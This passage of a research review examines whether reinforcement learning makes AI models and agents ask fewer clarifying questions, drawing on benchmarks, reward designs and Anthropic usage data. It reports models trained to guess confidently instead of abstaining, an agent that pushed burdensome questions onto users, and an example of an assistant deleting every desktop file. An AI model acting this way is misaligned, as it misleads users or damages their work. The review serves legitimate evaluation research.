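Even if the newer model gets 29 right, the probability is still 6.25%. So 30 tasks can't reliably distinguish better inference from luck.

If the older model's true accuracy is 80%, the newer model's is 95%, and their errors are independent, then out of 120 tasks the newer model should succeed where the older one fails on about 23, and the reverse should happen on about 5. Two equally accurate models would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tests. If the newer model stops asking on 30 of every 100 tasks, the tester must start with about 400 tasks to collect 120 suitable ones.

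A tie on 30 tasks is weak evidence too. If true accuracy had risen from 80% to 87%, the newer model would still get 24 or fewer right almost one time in five. The tester would then wrongly conclude that only the threshold had moved. Repeating the same 30 tasks doesn't solve this, because a model tends to make the same mistake on the same task.

### A stronger model that asks less

Published results allow a rough comparison of this kind between different models. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed or blurred key details in questions from four tests of mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. A simulated user supplied a missing detail if the model asked about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every missing detail before answering in 12% of cases, compared with 21% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Gemini answered 57% of the questions correctly and Qwen 33%.

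The stronger models seem to do better on the incomplete questions because they are better at the underlying questions, with little sign that they are better at filling the gaps. Gemini averages 93% on the complete questions in the four original tests, compared with 56% for Qwen. Dividing each model's incomplete score by its complete score gives 0.61 for Gemini, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.61 for GPT-4.1.

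The comparison is imprecise because the incomplete questions come from a sample of each original test and all three models could ask for help. Gemini also kept the same ratio with fewer answers from the user, which may count somewhat in its favor.

### What reasoning training does to a model that should decline

Comparing a model before and after one round of training rules out many other causes, because the tester can keep the tasks and instructions the same. Most experiments of this kind measure abstention, which means not giving a definite answer. Abstention includes asking for clarification, but also saying "I don't know" or pointing out that a question has no answer.

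*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer definitively, including questions with missing details or unclear intent. Two of the models, which had extra training to reason at length, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting reasoning models reason for longer usually made them more accurate but even less likely to abstain.

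That average comes from only two pairs of models, and the model that graded the responses was right on only 88% of a sample checked by people. But the researchers also examined Tülu 3, a series of models with a saved version from each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention. This evidence is more direct because each version was made from the one before it.

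In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) compared four small models before and after training them on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. After training, the models almost never declined problems that lacked necessary information. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable and a reward for declining those.

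| Model | Declined after ordinary training | Declined with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

Better inference can't explain the loss, since the models couldn't find the missing facts. The results support the argument that rewarding only correct answers trains models to guess. For the three larger models, the remedy caused a fairly small drop in scores, of 2 to 5 percentage points on school word problems and 3 to 8 on a set of 40 competition problems. It hardly worked for the smallest model.

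Further results from Tong and colleagues suggest that how often a model asks can change separately from how often it declines to answer. Their scoring gives the most credit for asking about the missing fact, less for an answer that leaves it as a variable, and less again for declining. Assumptions score lowest, especially unstated ones. On one set of unanswerable problems, training on complete problems cut Qwen3-8B's score from 33.5 to 8.8, while a separate score for saying "I don't know" rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.1. Counting only refusals would have missed the drop. The model probably asked or gave conditional answers less often, or left more of its assumptions unstated.

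The effect also depends on how the model behaved before training. On the researchers' own test, the same training cut the score of the larger Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3, but Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.3 to 6.2. Llama's score was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

### Shorter reasoning and better abstention

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs. The paper attributes it to reasoning training, which is likely the cause, but the released versions of a model can differ in other ways too.

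The reasoning models often noted within the first quarter of their written reasoning that something was missing, then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that penalizes reasoning after that point:

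$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct decision to abstain, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If that sentence is the 10th and the model correctly abstains after 40 sentences, the score is 0.625. If it correctly abstains after 12, the score is about 0.92.

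The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a set of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. The new reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

But a simpler reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, and it lowered scores on answerable questions by only 2 points. Even a plain length penalty helped, although it lowered those scores by 9 points. All three rewards gave credit for abstaining when information was missing, which was probably more important than the penalty for long reasoning. Pressure to be brief therefore doesn't have to make a model guess, as long as training also rewards it for abstaining when it can't know the answer.

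### An agent that could ask during training

Most of these experiments involve a single reply, with no files to search and no user to answer questions. Sun and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an agent's work. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the relevant parts of a software project and to answer research questions, with a simulated user available throughout.

One version received a reward only for completing the task. Its score on the coding task rose from 38.6 to 56.8, but its "proactivity" score, the share of sessions that require little effort from the user, hardly changed, going from 43.7 to 42.5 on coding and from 37.6 to 39.6 on research. If the agent gets a vague request wrong without having asked a question, the session counts as high effort, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

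These results neither show nor rule out that rewarding task success suppresses questions when the agent has a user to ask. An agent that completes more tasks correctly without asking also demands less effort, so improvement on the tasks could have hidden a fall in questions.

Another version was rewarded for completing tasks and following the user's communication preferences, but not penalized for burdensome questions. It asked more and more questions that the user could answer only with a lot of work or not at all. Some of the preferences called for several questions, which may have contributed to the increase. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents ask fewer questions, and can even teach them to shift their work onto the user.

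### Bringing questions back

When trained with all three rewards, including the penalty for burdensome questions, Sun and colleagues' agent asked about every vague coding request, up from 50%. For vague research requests, the rate rose from 51% to 85%. The agent still rarely asked questions when the request was precise.

Other researchers have rewarded the questions themselves. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to handle hotel, restaurant and train bookings. The model earned points for writing its reasoning and question in the right format, and for the quality of the question, which a second model scored on criteria such as relevance and clarity. Training did not reward the model for completing the booking.

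Even so, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation length fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A good early question can evidently save several later exchanges. Another method, which taught the model to prefer conversations with clarifying questions over failed ones without them, reached 45.7%, so the form of reinforcement learning may not matter much. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, and neither success nor the number of turns shows whether the model asked only when it needed to.

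CIGAsk, the method from Li and colleagues, rewards both the decision to ask and the usefulness of the reply. The researchers removed each part in turn and tested each resulting version on questions about financial tables. Every version of the reinforcement learning had a simulated user available.

| Training of the 7B model | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Answer score |
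|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus a reward for useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus a reward for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When rewarded for correct answers, the model asked few questions, even though the user would have replied. It started out never asking, so it had little chance to learn that questions helped. Directly rewarding it for asking at the right time had by far the largest effect, while the reward for useful replies mainly improved the answers that followed.

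The full method also asks many unnecessary questions. Only 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about six in ten of the trained model's questions would be about queries that were already clear. Each version comes from a single training run, so smaller differences between versions may not be reliable.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they rewarded questions about missing details. On a separate set of instructions for agents, their model asked questions on 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but directly answered only 63% of the clear ones, down from 100%. The percentages suggest that the set had only 17 vague instructions and 8 clear ones, so these rates are very rough.

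These experiments show that developers can train models to ask, but not that earlier training had taught the models not to, since a reward can create a new habit as well as restore a lost one. The 0% starting point for CIGAsk isn't evidence of a loss either, because the original Qwen2.5-7B did ask when a prompt offered the choice. It asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous queries and 41% of clear ones, so it didn't ask more often when a question was needed.

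To show that training suppressed questions, researchers would need to measure how often the agent asks before and after that training. They would then repeat the training on the same tasks from the same starting point, changing only whether a user answers and whether the reward takes questions into account. If asking fell without a user but held steady with one, the training conditions would be the cause. Shi and colleagues came close to this for refusals by measuring the models before training and then varying the training data. A similar experiment for agents would have to include files that answer some of the questions, to test whether inference also improved.

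### What real use shows

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some evidence from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

People stepped in less while getting better results, which gives some support to the benign explanation. If the agent had just started guessing more, its results on hard tasks would probably have suffered. But the figures cover interventions by people and don't show how often the agent asked clarifying questions. The staff were also gaining experience, and the software around the model may have changed. Because autonomy rose smoothly across model releases, Anthropic concluded that growing capability probably wasn't the only cause.

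The same research shows that Claude Code does ask questions in ordinary use. On the most complex tasks, it stops for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to CFA UK's summary. Its questions also increase faster than human interruptions as tasks become more complex, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews. The figure covers 500,000 sessions.

We would expect that pattern from an agent that notices when it needs help. But complex tasks also have more gaps, so the pattern doesn't show whether the agent asks often enough. It also can't show a decline in questions, because it comes from comparing different tasks rather than older and newer models.

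Only some of the agent's stops are about unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports Anthropic's finding that 35% of stops offered a choice between approaches, 21% gathered diagnostic information and 13% clarified vague requests. Offering a choice can be a way to clarify the request if the answer depends on the user's preferences, but it can also pass a technical decision to someone who has no view on it. A company that counted every stop as clarification could therefore see a fall because the agent had learned to make technical decisions itself.

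The reasons people interrupt an agent can suggest what it failed to ask. In the same breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context. In some of these cases, the agent may have filled the gap incorrectly or never noticed it. In others, the user may have remembered a detail before the agent needed it.

A better measure would be how often users correct actions that the agent took without asking. The company could check whether the user reversed each action or restated the request soon afterwards, and whether the correction concerned the user's intent or a technical mistake. If corrections fell along with questions on similar tasks, that would support better inference as the explanation, but if corrections rose as questions fell, that would suggest that the agent was guessing instead of asking.

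Even then, corrections would reveal only the errors that users noticed. An experienced user who lets the agent run unattended may notice fewer. The company could ask users what they had meant in a random sample of sessions, including those where nobody complained.

### When asking less is the policy

Developers may also want their models to ask fewer questions. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." A model could follow this guideline by stating an assumption instead of asking a question, as long as the question wasn't needed.

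In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives more specific advice for models that take actions. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate".

This advice resembles the threshold rule because it directs questions toward actions where an assumption matters. It also lets the model ask less about other things. But it doesn't define "appropriate" numerically, so a developer could train a model with a threshold of either 0.7 or 0.95 and still follow the written policy.

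According to Darwin AI, Anthropic trains Claude to recognize when it is uncertain and ask for help. If that training works, it would counteract other training that pushes Claude to guess, and a fall in Claude's question rate would show only the combined effect of the two.

A deliberate reduction in questions can still harm users if the agent needs too little confidence to act without asking, given the damage a mistake could do. The tester can check for this by grouping the missing questions by the action they concerned. Fewer questions about how to name a temporary file would fit a policy of asking only when it matters, but fewer questions about which branch to delete would not, unless the agent had become better at finding the answer.
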